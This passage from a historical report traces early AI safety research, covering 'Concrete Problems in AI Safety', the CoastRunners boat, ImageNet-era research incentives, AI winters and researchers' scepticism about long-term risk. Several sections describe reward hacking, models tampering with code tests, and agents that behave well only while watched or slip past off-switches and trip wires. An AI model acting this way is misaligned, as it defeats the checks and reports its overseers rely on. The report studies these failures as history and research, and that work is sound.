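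The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions that differ from its training. A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Machine-learning systems often perform badly in new conditions while still assigning high confidence to their answers. A standard remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. If noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech recogniser's training data but will make up 50% of what it hears in use, each noisy example gets a weight of 50 and each clean one a weight of about one half. The result then depends heavily on a few noisy recordings, and the method cannot help if the training data contain none. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same in the new setting, which cannot be checked without labelled data from that setting.

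### Long-term worries as experiments

Amodei and colleagues thought these problems had received so little attention because simple systems seldom ran into them. An agent is likely to have many side effects only in a complex environment, and it needs some sophistication to hack its reward dangerously. They expected the problems to grow as reinforcement learning improved, environments became richer, and systems began to act directly instead of through people. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called them "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". He also described most of the earlier discussion as very hypothetical and speculative.

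The paper offered something to do about each problem straight away.

| Problem | Suggested first experiment |
|---|---|
| Side effects | An agent moves a block past vases, which stand in new places every time, and nobody tells it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | An agent in a physics simulation can distort what it sees, and has to learn to pursue its real goal anyway |
| Scalable oversight | An agent learns to balance a pole when it sees its reward in only 10% of attempts |
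| Safe exploration | Agents face many small worlds with different traps, which a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | A speech recogniser trains on standard recordings, then has to report accurately how unsure it is about noisy or accented speech |

Several of the experiments proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) grew out of long-term worries. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about machines that seize control of their own reward, and one proposed experiment tests this with a simulated agent that can distort the light reaching its sensors. To study how people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves, the paper suggests starting with a pole-balancing task and then moving to Atari games in which the agent rarely sees its score. A graduate student could start on either problem without having an opinion about superintelligence.

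According to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible at the time. Some answers came quickly. OpenAI had already added a few of the problems to Gym, its collection of test environments. Krakovna reported that by December Chelsea Finn and her colleagues had the first practical algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The following year Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two others trained agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. jefftk explains that a second program learned to predict these judgements, so people only had to judge the cases where the system was least certain. This joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind was a direct attempt at scalable oversight.

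### Whether existing systems were the right place to start

Very capable systems might fail in ways that no system of 2016 could. An agent that understands it is being tested may behave well until the tests are over, and one that guesses its makers will install an off-switch may find a way around it before they first use it. Researchers could not study either failure in a cleaning robot that bumps into vases, so they could solve all five problems for the systems they had and still be unprepared for the more capable systems that worried Bostrom.

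"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests trip wires as one defence against reward hacking. A trip wire is a weakness that the designers leave in the system on purpose. If the agent exploits it, they know that something is wrong and can stop the agent. Amodei and colleagues admit that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and do its harm less obviously. Trip wires would probably work well in an experiment with an agent that plays Atari games, because such an agent cannot recognise them.

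MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 conference talk, assumes that AGI may have much in common with present-day machine learning and lists six problems with highly capable systems. The first is that their actions will be hard to evaluate, which is close to the problem of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI worked at a more philosophical level and had not focused much on modern machine learning. That was a fair description of MIRI's earlier work, but by the summer of 2016 the two programmes listed some of the same problems.

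Amodei told Baum that he was glad someone was thinking about the extreme scenarios, and called his disagreement tactical. He thought the scenarios in Bostrom's book were what side effects and reward hacking would look like in a system more powerful than people, so work on weak systems would help with strong ones. He also wanted what he called an empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects that a system has some problem, tests the system, finds that it has part of the problem, and tries again.

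A year later he made the same argument to Wiblin, saying that a wrong objective could cause trouble in a video-game agent or in an AGI. He saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. But he did not think this was the likely outcome, or that preventing it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem, views he attributed to people at places like MIRI. He thought there might be a better than even chance that safety would prove manageable as AGI came closer, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm.

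He also gave jefftk a reason for starting early. He said researchers had put most of their effort into making systems predict and act, and very little into giving them complicated goals. If that continued, they would reach AGI with hardly any experience of specifying such goals. Research on goals for weak systems would give them that experience and be useful in the meantime.

This argument is persuasive for failures that appear first in weak systems, in a milder form, but less so for failures that depend on an agent understanding its own situation. Researchers get no warning of those from the feedback loop until agents have that understanding, and by then the agents may be able to hide the failure. But in 2016 nobody had such an agent to experiment on. The alternative was theory, and *Safely Interruptible Agents* had just shown how much a theory could leave out when it had to assume that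 the agent can undo anything.

### The boat that did not finish the race

Six months after *Concrete Problems*, OpenAI had a real, measured example of reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Amodei and Jack Clark, describes how its researchers were training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, through the Universe platform. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

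The agent found a lagoon away from the main course where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Although it was not running the race, its score, the benchmark's only measure, was on average 20% higher than human players achieved.

The evidence comes from one game, and OpenAI did not report how many times it had trained the agent or how many people it had compared the agent with. The case is still more informative than the hypothetical example of pouring bleach down a drain, because nobody invented it to make a point. Competent researchers had chosen a reward that looked sensible, and an ordinary learning program found a way to earn it without doing what they intended. The program did not have to be intelligent or know anything about boats to do this.

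Google DeepMind (2020) later traced the problem to the targets, which acted as a shaping reward, meaning a small reward along the way that makes a long task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless the designers give every position on the course a value and reward the agent only for the change in value when it moves. A boat that circles back to the same place then gains roughly nothing. This would have fixed the problem in the lagoon, provided that the designers had noticed that the targets were a shaping reward.

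Amodei and Clark suggested broader remedies. An agent could imitate people, most of whom try to finish the course. People could also rate its attempts, and very little of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could play many racing games and infer that the goal is usually to finish. But they warned that if those games gave only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might conclude that doing so was also a minor mistake when the stakes were higher.

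There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that designers can solve the problem by choosing better measures. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if doing better on one can never mean doing worse on the other. If the agent can choose any policy, including partly random ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them rewards everything equally. Designers who cannot write down exactly what they want therefore have to limit what the agent can do or keep checking its behavior.

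### The five problems in 2025 and 2026

All five problems were still relevant in 2025 and 2026, although the usual example was now a language model rather than a cleaning robot. Reward hacking has changed least. Developers train models to write code that passes automatic tests, and a model can earn the reward by tampering with the tests or by writing code that works only for them. Scalable oversight has become more pressing because models now produce work that their supervisors cannot easily check. Side effects and safe exploration now matter for software as well as robots, since an agent that can delete files or reach other computers can do damage, even during training. Distributional shift now includes the question of whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave the same way in use. If the model can distinguish tests from use, this becomes the difficulty that *Concrete Problems*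 raised in its remark about trip wires.

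## How machine-learning research chose its problems

By 2012, machine-learning researchers had a well-established habit of choosing problems on which they could measure progress, and this left little room for questions about machines that nobody had built. *Concrete Problems* suited them because it proposed an experiment for each of its five problems.

### From a dataset to a research budget

The process starts when someone turns a task into a dataset and a score. Other researchers try to beat the best score. When a method succeeds, a conference accepts the paper, and a company hires some of its authors and pays for more research of the same kind. The ImageNet challenge went through all these steps between 2010 and 2014.

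To score object recognition, the organisers of the ImageNet contest had to decide which mistakes mattered. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a "hierarchical" measure from the early contests, under which mistaking a dog for a container ship counted as a worse error than mistaking one breed of dog for another. This measure ranked the entries in the same order as a plain count of errors, so from 2012 the organisers used only the plain count. The plain count was a reasonable way to pick a winner, but it treated every mistake as equally bad. When Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas, that mistake would have counted the same as any other under this kind of score.

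| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America, with two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% |

The figures up to 2014 are for programs trained only on the supplied photographs. The organisers changed which 1,000 categories they used before the 2011 and 2012 contests, but considered the results comparable because the scale stayed the same. The last figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the task.

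Each good result drew in more people. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than the 21 in the previous three years combined, and in 2014, 36 did. Most of the 2013 entries and almost all the 2014 entries used the same kind of deep network as AlexNet. Two leading vision conferences gave their 2013 best-paper awards to work on large-scale recognition. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that types of model, such as deep learning, guide and organise what researchers do, and the contest is a clear example.

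The lists of entrants also show that companies hired academics who had competed. Two of the eight members of Google's winning team in 2014, Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet, had entered the year before from Berkeley and New York University. Sermanet's 2013 team, which won the contest's object-locating task, also included LeCun and Fergus, who both took posts at Facebook. Katz's *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) lists 11 academics whom large companies recruited to head AI laboratories, each of whom had between 5 and 58 NIPS papers by 2016. Katz chose the names himself, so the list gives examples of such hiring but doesn't measure how common it was.

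Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, estimated how much deep learning increased the companies' research. They took 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and used the conferences outside AI to calculate how many papers each group of firms or universities would probably have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate. The top 50 universities published 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. The method assumes that nothing else set AI conferences apart after 2012, and the averages include years after 2016, when the companies were larger.

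In 2012, a researcher who wanted to know how people could keep control of a machine more capable than themselves had no such machine to collect data from and no agreed way to score an answer. The researcher would therefore have dropped the question before any reviewer or employer could reject it, even if nobody was hostile to it. The best alternative was to prove a theorem, as Orseau and Armstrong later did, because reviewers also accepted theory.

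Researchers could take up a new subject quickly once someone supplied a numerical measure for it. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, labelled an altered image of a panda as a gibbon, a weakness that its ImageNet score had not shown. Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates on such altered images, called adversarial examples, which gave other researchers results to improve on.

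### What researchers tested and what they valued

Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, complained about this way of working in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), a few months before AlexNet won. She reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which ranks with NIPS among the field's leading conferences, and found that 148 reported experiments. Of those, 55 used datasets from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, and 57 used artificial data; 34 (23%) used no other data. Only one of the 148 explained what its results meant for the subject the data came from.

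The archive's datasets include one for telling iris species apart and one for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Wagstaff wrote that many researchers had pursued the best iris or mushroom classifier without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for irises, but anyone about to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%, and averaging accuracy over several datasets hides this difference. She put much of the blame on reviewers, who she said wanted a new algorithm or new theory and did not ask whether an improvement mattered to anyone outside the field.

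Her counts support part of this complaint better than the rest. More than three quarters of the papers with experiments used some non-synthetic data from outside the archive, so the standard datasets were less dominant than she suggests. Her finding that only one paper interpreted its results is much stronger evidence. She counted what researchers tested their methods on, which does not establish why they chose their problems. *AI Evaluation* (2014) makes a narrower criticism, that researchers valued a statistically significant win on a few datasets more than good average performance on a large collection.

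Wagstaff proposed six challenges to encourage the field to aim higher. They included saving a life through a diagnosis, saving $100 million through better decisions, and halving the number of cybersecurity break-ins. None was about controlling more capable machines. Even a critic looking for neglected problems left this one out, so the fixation on datasets cannot be the whole reason for its absence.

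In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from NIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. Most papers (68%) mentioned no societal need that the work might meet. Only two mentioned any possible harm, and only one of those discussed it.

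Some of these omissions are unsurprising. One of the papers presented fast algorithms for a step in geometry, which poses no obvious harm. But the sample also included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces, and those did not mention harm either. "Harm" here covered any kind, from biased decisions to surveillance, so the share of papers that mentioned losing control of AI cannot have been larger than the share that mentioned harm.

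Half of the sampled papers came from before 2012 and half from after 2016, so the study did not directly measure the period this report covers. It seems unlikely, though possible, that highly cited papers discussed harms in 2014 and stopped by 2018.

Companies became much more prominent in the research between the two samples. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. For the largest technology companies, it rose from 13% to 47%. If papers with company funding are included, the share with ties to companies rose from 45% to 79%. At most two of the older papers mentioned a harm, although about three quarters of them had no company author. Researchers were therefore already leaving harms out of their papers before companies hired so many of them.

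### What products needed

Companies with many customers had reason to keep judging programs by their average score, since a small improvement reaches every customer. Katz cites Microsoft researchers who wrote in 2017 that when a program predicts which advertisements people will click on, a gain of even 0.1% in accuracy could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Farquhar's estimate for all company research on AI safety in 2016 is $1.6 million, less than a hundredth of that. Managers therefore had a financial reason to assign an additional researcher to advertising, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

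Google DeepMind credits Google Brain with a machine translation method and with systems that rank search results and place advertisements. More generally, *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) describes an earlier analysis of AI papers, which found that companies concentrated on deep learning applications and computing infrastructure and took less interest in other AI techniques.

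Better infrastructure then raised the cost of competing. According to Ahmed and Wahed, the computing power used in AI research doubled about every two years until 2011 and every 3.4 months from 2012. They cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, cost $35 million, when the world's largest university robotics laboratory had an annual budget of $90 million. As beating a score came to depend more on computing power, the organisations that owned the computers gained influence over which scores researchers tried to beat.

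Product needs explain Google Brain's research agenda much better than DeepMind's. DeepMind worked on programs that played Atari games and Go, which nobody was going to make money from directly.

### One algorithm and 49 games

DeepMind's Atari agent is the best test of whether the benchmark system kept long-term AI out of machine-learning research. The company was openly trying to build general AI, and it pursued that aim through a benchmark called the Arcade Learning Environment. This is a collection of dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. Researchers used it to evaluate "general competency in AI", according to *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015).

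The agent, DQN, used a form of Q-learning to estimate how much future score each joystick movement would lead to. A deep network is hard to train this way, partly because successive moments in a game look alike. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) dealt with this by storing the agent's past experience in a memory and training the network on small random batches from it. DeepMind used the same network design and training procedure for every game, and by 2015 it had extended the work to 49 games.

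DQN had a kind of generality that researchers could measure with game scores. Earlier programs had often relied on features that people designed for the task, but DeepMind used the same learning procedure for a shooting game and a game of table tennis. The procedure was general, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Liang and colleagues reported state-of-the-art play using simple linear representations that imitated some of the assumptions built into DQN's network. Part of DQN's success may therefore have come from assumptions that happened to suit Atari games.

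Katz adds objections from a group of cognitive scientists. The agent had the equivalent of about 38 days of play, yet a person with two hours of practice could beat it at games that required longer-term planning. A person can also decide to lose as quickly as possible, or to reach the next level by the smallest margin, while the agent would have needed retraining to do anything other than maximise its score.

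Even so, DQN is strong evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that researchers ignored general AI because they couldn't measure it. DeepMind found a way to measure it and became famous for the results. The explanation works better for alignment, because a benchmark treats the score as the definition of success, while alignment research is about cases where the score doesn't match the designer's intention. OpenAI's boat would have looked successful in a table of results, and someone had to watch it play to see that anything was wrong.

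Many of the experiments in *Concrete Problems* did not need the technology of 2016. A simulated block that has to get past some vases is a simple program, and Orseau and Armstrong's two-position example can be worked out with pencil and paper. Any well-equipped group could have built a small set of safety tests in 2012, and the field rewarded people who created successful benchmarks, as it did with ImageNet. The lack of a benchmark explains why an ordinary researcher would leave the subject alone, but not why almost nobody with the necessary skills tried to create one. That must have depended on what these people believed about the danger or what they expected colleagues to think of them.

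### The case for narrow problems

There were good arguments for choosing problems this way. In 1966 a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Group implied that researchers could build significant parts of an artificial visual system, including object recognition, in one summer. Almost fifty years later, groups competing to classify photographs into 1,000 categories cut the error rate nearly eightfold in five years. *Introduction to Computer Vision* attributes such progress to the competition as well as the dataset, because every group trained on the same pictures and took the same test.

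A shared test also helps researchers find out why results are improving. In the ImageNet contest for detecting several objects in one picture, the winning score rose from 22.6% to 43.9% between 2013 and 2014, but the later teams had more training data. The organisers compared programs with and without the extra data and found that each addition of data raised the score by only about one to four percentage points. A team from Amsterdam improved its result by nearly six points on the same data by changing its method. The organisers concluded that better methods had contributed a great deal to the improvement.

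Benchmark results could also make researchers reconsider an unfashionable approach. Most vision researchers had dismissed neural networks until AlexNet's score changed their minds. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) uses the long neglect of deep learning as an example of how researchers can drop a good idea for bad reasons. It also argues that researchers chase top benchmark scores for reputation and money even when the scores are poor guides to performance in real use, though in this case a top score ended the neglect.

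Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for research and recommend several specific goals instead. Researchers disagree about what the term means, and a vague goal makes it hard to say what an experiment has tested or what would count as failure. A researcher in 2013 could have given much the same reason for ignoring long-term AI. Without a way to tell good answers from bad ones, years of work might produce only opinions.

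This is a reasonable defence of how most researchers spent their time, but a weaker one of how the field divided its effort. Progress on ImageNet would hardly have slowed if a few dozen researchers had instead worked out how to make long-term questions measurable. Researchers can also study alignment without defining AGI. Whether a robot will learn to avoid its off-switch is quite a specific question, and Orseau and Armstrong could say exactly what would count as success.

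### Whether "AI" was a new name for data analysis

Katz, a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, disputed that an AI revolution had taken place. He argued that large companies had taken the statistical analysis of very large datasets, which they had promoted for years as "big data", and relabelled it AI. In his account, they did this partly by hiring the academics who worked on such analysis and partly by encouraging the belief that superhuman AI was close. The talk of wild futures also drew attention away from surveillance, which had become an embarrassing subject after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

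His main evidence is how often people used the term "artificial intelligence". In a database of academic and media sources, mentions rose most sharply in 2013, after "big data" had already become popular. At NIPS, the share of papers containing the term roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, although the conference was still mainly about machine learning. He notes that older branches of AI, such as knowledge representation, remained outside the conference's focus and were of little interest to its corporate sponsors.

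These counts fit his account, but they fit others too. They would also have risen sharply in 2013 if AlexNet's victory in late 2012 had impressed people. At NIPS the steepest increase began in the 2000s, before Google, Facebook and Baidu had deep-learning laboratories, so those laboratories cannot have started it. Relabelling research also cannot lower an error rate on a fixed set of photographs.

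Katz is more convincing when he argues that a good score meant less than the companies' publicity implied. He tested Google's image-captioning program on photographs he chose because understanding them takes some knowledge of history. One, from 1960, shows US marshals escorting Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old Black girl, into a newly desegregated school. The program captioned it "a group of men standing next to each other". A few hand-picked photographs can't establish how often the program failed, but they do illustrate how much an average score can leave out.

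If Katz is right, companies talked about long-term AI too much, so there is no silence to explain. DeepMind said in presentations that its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In 2016 Ng wrote on Twitter that machines could now automate pretty much anything a normal person can do in less than a second, a claim he later softened. But these statements were about what AI could do, and a company could promise enormous capabilities in its publicity without paying anyone to study how people would control them.

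## The professional cost of discussing human-level AI

Earlier AI researchers had forecast human-level machines, failed to build them, and lost funding and respect. As a result, by 2012 a researcher who talked about human-level AI risked looking unserious. That risk discouraged some worried people from speaking up, but its larger effect was probably to keep most researchers from ever thinking about the question.

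### Failed forecasts and AI winters

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, tried to work out how far the field's past hype should count against new forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, then traced published predictions to their original sources. Muehlhauser (2016) puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

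Some of the most notorious forecasts were milder than people remember, or may never have been made. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including those that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The same article described a robot as able to explore the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

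Critics remembered the famous predictions of AI's founders, but most computer scientists had not shared the founders' confidence. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American researchers working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Funding fell at about the same time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its spending on academic AI in 1973 and 1974. In Britain, a critical report by James Lighthill led the government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how bad the period was, and one counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. But those whose histories Muehlhauser read agreed that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and to guard against optimistic predictions.

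He found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The collection of forecasts he worked from includes only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. He knew of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005.

The number of forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Contractors working with MIRI collected the 65 forecasts, and 41 of them came from either a close circle of 1990s futurists or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser suspected that people in machine-learning circles would have found different ones. The long gap between surveys is harder to explain by a biased search, and it is consistent with the historians' accounts.

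AI recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. By 1986, one of them was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about such commercial programs and hardly about human-level machines. Even so, older researchers were nervous. In 1984, near the height of the boom, several of them held a panel at the annual meeting of the field's main professional society, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The moderator, Drew McDermott, said researchers had to prevent an "AI winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He had written in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery.

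The chronology in the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, as it stood in 2014, includes the 1987 collapse of the market for Lisp machines, which were computers built to run AI programs. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme, cancelled its new spending on AI.

McDermott's call for discipline was aimed at people who promised too much, and it did not rule out discussing what might go wrong if someone eventually built a human-level machine. But a warning about losing control of very capable machines assumes that such machines are possible, and perhaps that they are coming soon. Researchers who had trained themselves to distrust that assumption could easily see the warning as more hype.

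### The lesson that deep-learning researchers learned

Some researchers responded to the AI winters by avoiding the word "AI". *Artificial intelligence* (2016), an essay in Prospect by an AI professor, says that many people in machine learning stopped calling themselves AI researchers, while those who kept the name often turned to narrower technical problems. The professor writes that the field had fought hard for scientific respect and wanted to avoid anything that looked like hype.

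Neural network researchers had already suffered two backlashes against exaggerated claims, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. In a 2013 online post quoted in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), Yann LeCun, who was soon to join Facebook, wrote that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and could not deliver. He repeated the point as head of Facebook's laboratory, warning in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning* that comparing deep learning to the brain gave it a dangerous aura of magic.

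LeCun knew from his own career that working on an unfashionable idea could hurt a researcher professionally. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, he remembers a "black period" when other researchers mocked neural networks and sometimes saw people like him as "marginal crazy people". He gave up working on neural networks from 1996 to 2002.

By 2013 neural-network researchers had only just become respectable, and they had a lot to lose by taking up a second eccentric subject. But their history is evidence against the idea that they kept quiet out of timidity, because they had defended an approach that most of their colleagues thought was hopeless, and had turned out to be right. If LeCun had privately believed that superintelligence was an urgent danger, he would have been better prepared than most to say so and put up with the ridicule, so it is simpler to suppose that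 his public scepticism was sincere.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008, AAAI's president commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI, including whether machines might surpass human intelligence and whether people might lose control of them. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the 25-member panel. AAAI lists Ng, Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Sebastian Thrun and Peter Stone, who later led the first One Hundred Year Study report, among the other members. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were not on the panel, and neither were Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had been writing about the dangers of such machines.

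After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genetic material, though they did not think the two situations were alike. The biologists' field was moving so fast that they had recently halted some experiments, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

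That August, the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), which described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and draw attention back to shorter-term problems. But its members agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that technical work could establish how likely it was and what risks it would bring.

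Horvitz and Selman gave no probability for an intelligence explosion and almost no argument against one. They wrote that scientists should share the reasons for their comfort, but the only reason in the interim report is the field's slow progress, which appears in a comparison with the biologists. Readers who were not already convinced would have had to trust the experts' judgment.

The panel is also difficult to use as evidence of a taboo. David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, told a newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to design smarter versions of themselves, and that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He also said that it could happen within a couple of decades. The field's main professional society had therefore put a respected researcher with these views in charge of discussing them. However, readers could not tell from the interim report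 that he held them.

Very little seems to have followed from the panel. Its final report had not appeared when the chairs wrote their interim one. Three years later, a book on the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence starts to far outpace ours, reprinted the interim report as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). AAAI's page on the panel still has only that report and the slides from a conference briefing. There is no sign that AAAI funded the technical work its panel had recommended. The clearest continuation was Horvitz's privately funded One Hundred Year Study.

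Some of the panel's members later gave the long term more weight. Three of them, Horvitz, Stone and Sheila McIlraith, co-wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which called both the short-term and the long-term effects of AI critically important. AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. AGI was one of the topics, and Horvitz and Russell discussed it on video (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025).

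### Arguments from the wrong people

Another reason for AI researchers to keep their distance was that most of the people warning about superintelligence did not do AI research. Bostrom was a philosopher, and the AAAI panel's terms of reference cited Good, a statistician, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. In the 1990s, much of the discussion took place on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. According to Muehlhauser, a tight-knit group of futurists used these lists to discuss the singularity and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky often posted on Extropy Chat.

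About five years after the Asilomar meeting, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had thought developments in AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed to the panel too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped.

Outsiders could still face this reaction in February 2016, when Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference. According to the Prospect essay, several researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he had not earned. In a panel discussion afterwards, Etzioni drew supportive laughter when he said the talk was blissfully free of data, although he acknowledged the problem made this unavoidable. A doctoral student in the audience could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to side with Bostrom.

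It made some sense to discount the outsiders. They had not built the systems they were writing about, and they could not offer experiments. A working scientist cannot examine every alarming argument from outside the field, and asking who is making it is a quick way to choose. But the field's history was a poor reason to trust insiders instead. Simon and Minsky were among the world's most distinguished AI researchers when they made their failed predictions. Those failures showed that nobody could forecast AI well, and this applied to confident denials too. McAllester drew this conclusion on his blog. He recalled that John McCarthy, another founder of the field, used to say human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. McAllester thought that, with so much uncertainty, it was prudent to start considering how to make human-level AI friendly.

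Russell should have been difficult to dismiss as an outsider, since students at more than a thousand universities learned AI from his textbook. He began speaking publicly about the danger at a conference panel in 2013. In January 2015 he drafted the FLI open letter and was its first signatory, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Deep-learning researchers nevertheless dismissed him as "GOFAI", at least in the circles that David Krueger knew as a student. The term stands for "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach of programming intelligence with explicit rules and logic.

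This objection was weak because Russell mainly worried that a capable machine would pursue the wrong goal, which can happen whether its makers write its rules by hand or train it on data. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, was trained and still pursued the wrong goal. But the label let deep-learning researchers treat Russell, one of the best-known professors in AI, as someone who did not understand the systems that mattered.

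### Krueger in Montreal

Krueger's recollections are the most detailed first-hand account of how deep-learning researchers received the subject. He had assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away until he took Hinton's online course in late 2012, when he revised this to a couple of decades. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Bengio was one of his supervisors. He had read what he thought were fairly good arguments online that AI could take over, so he expected to find that the experts had sound reasons not to worry about human extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing people, or had not really thought about it.

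Few of them had thought about it. Krueger said little at first, partly because he did not know how people would react. In the first conversation he remembers, over drinks, another student in the laboratory asked what would happen once superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said it would probably eat the Earth, and what came after was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system might have vast ambitions and a better use for the planet's matter. The others seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

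The longest argument came after FLI released its open letter. Bengio had gone on Canadian radio to play down fears about AI, which he attributed to people reading too much science fiction. He sent the interview to his research group's mailing list, with an article that criticised the letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the research priorities that accompanied the letter lacked urgency, probably because FLI wanted wide support. In his view, the field needed to refocus radically on the risks, but political change was even more important, because competition would push countries and companies to use powerful AI whatever the long-term danger.

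He also quoted a passage from the priorities about the off-switch problem, which *Corrigibility* had left unsolved. To show that other researchers took the subject seriously, he linked to the interview series in which Legg had given his estimates.

The thread received 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Of the conversations in person, Krueger best remembers one in which Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Krueger says that nearly everyone he talked to about the subject in this period mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

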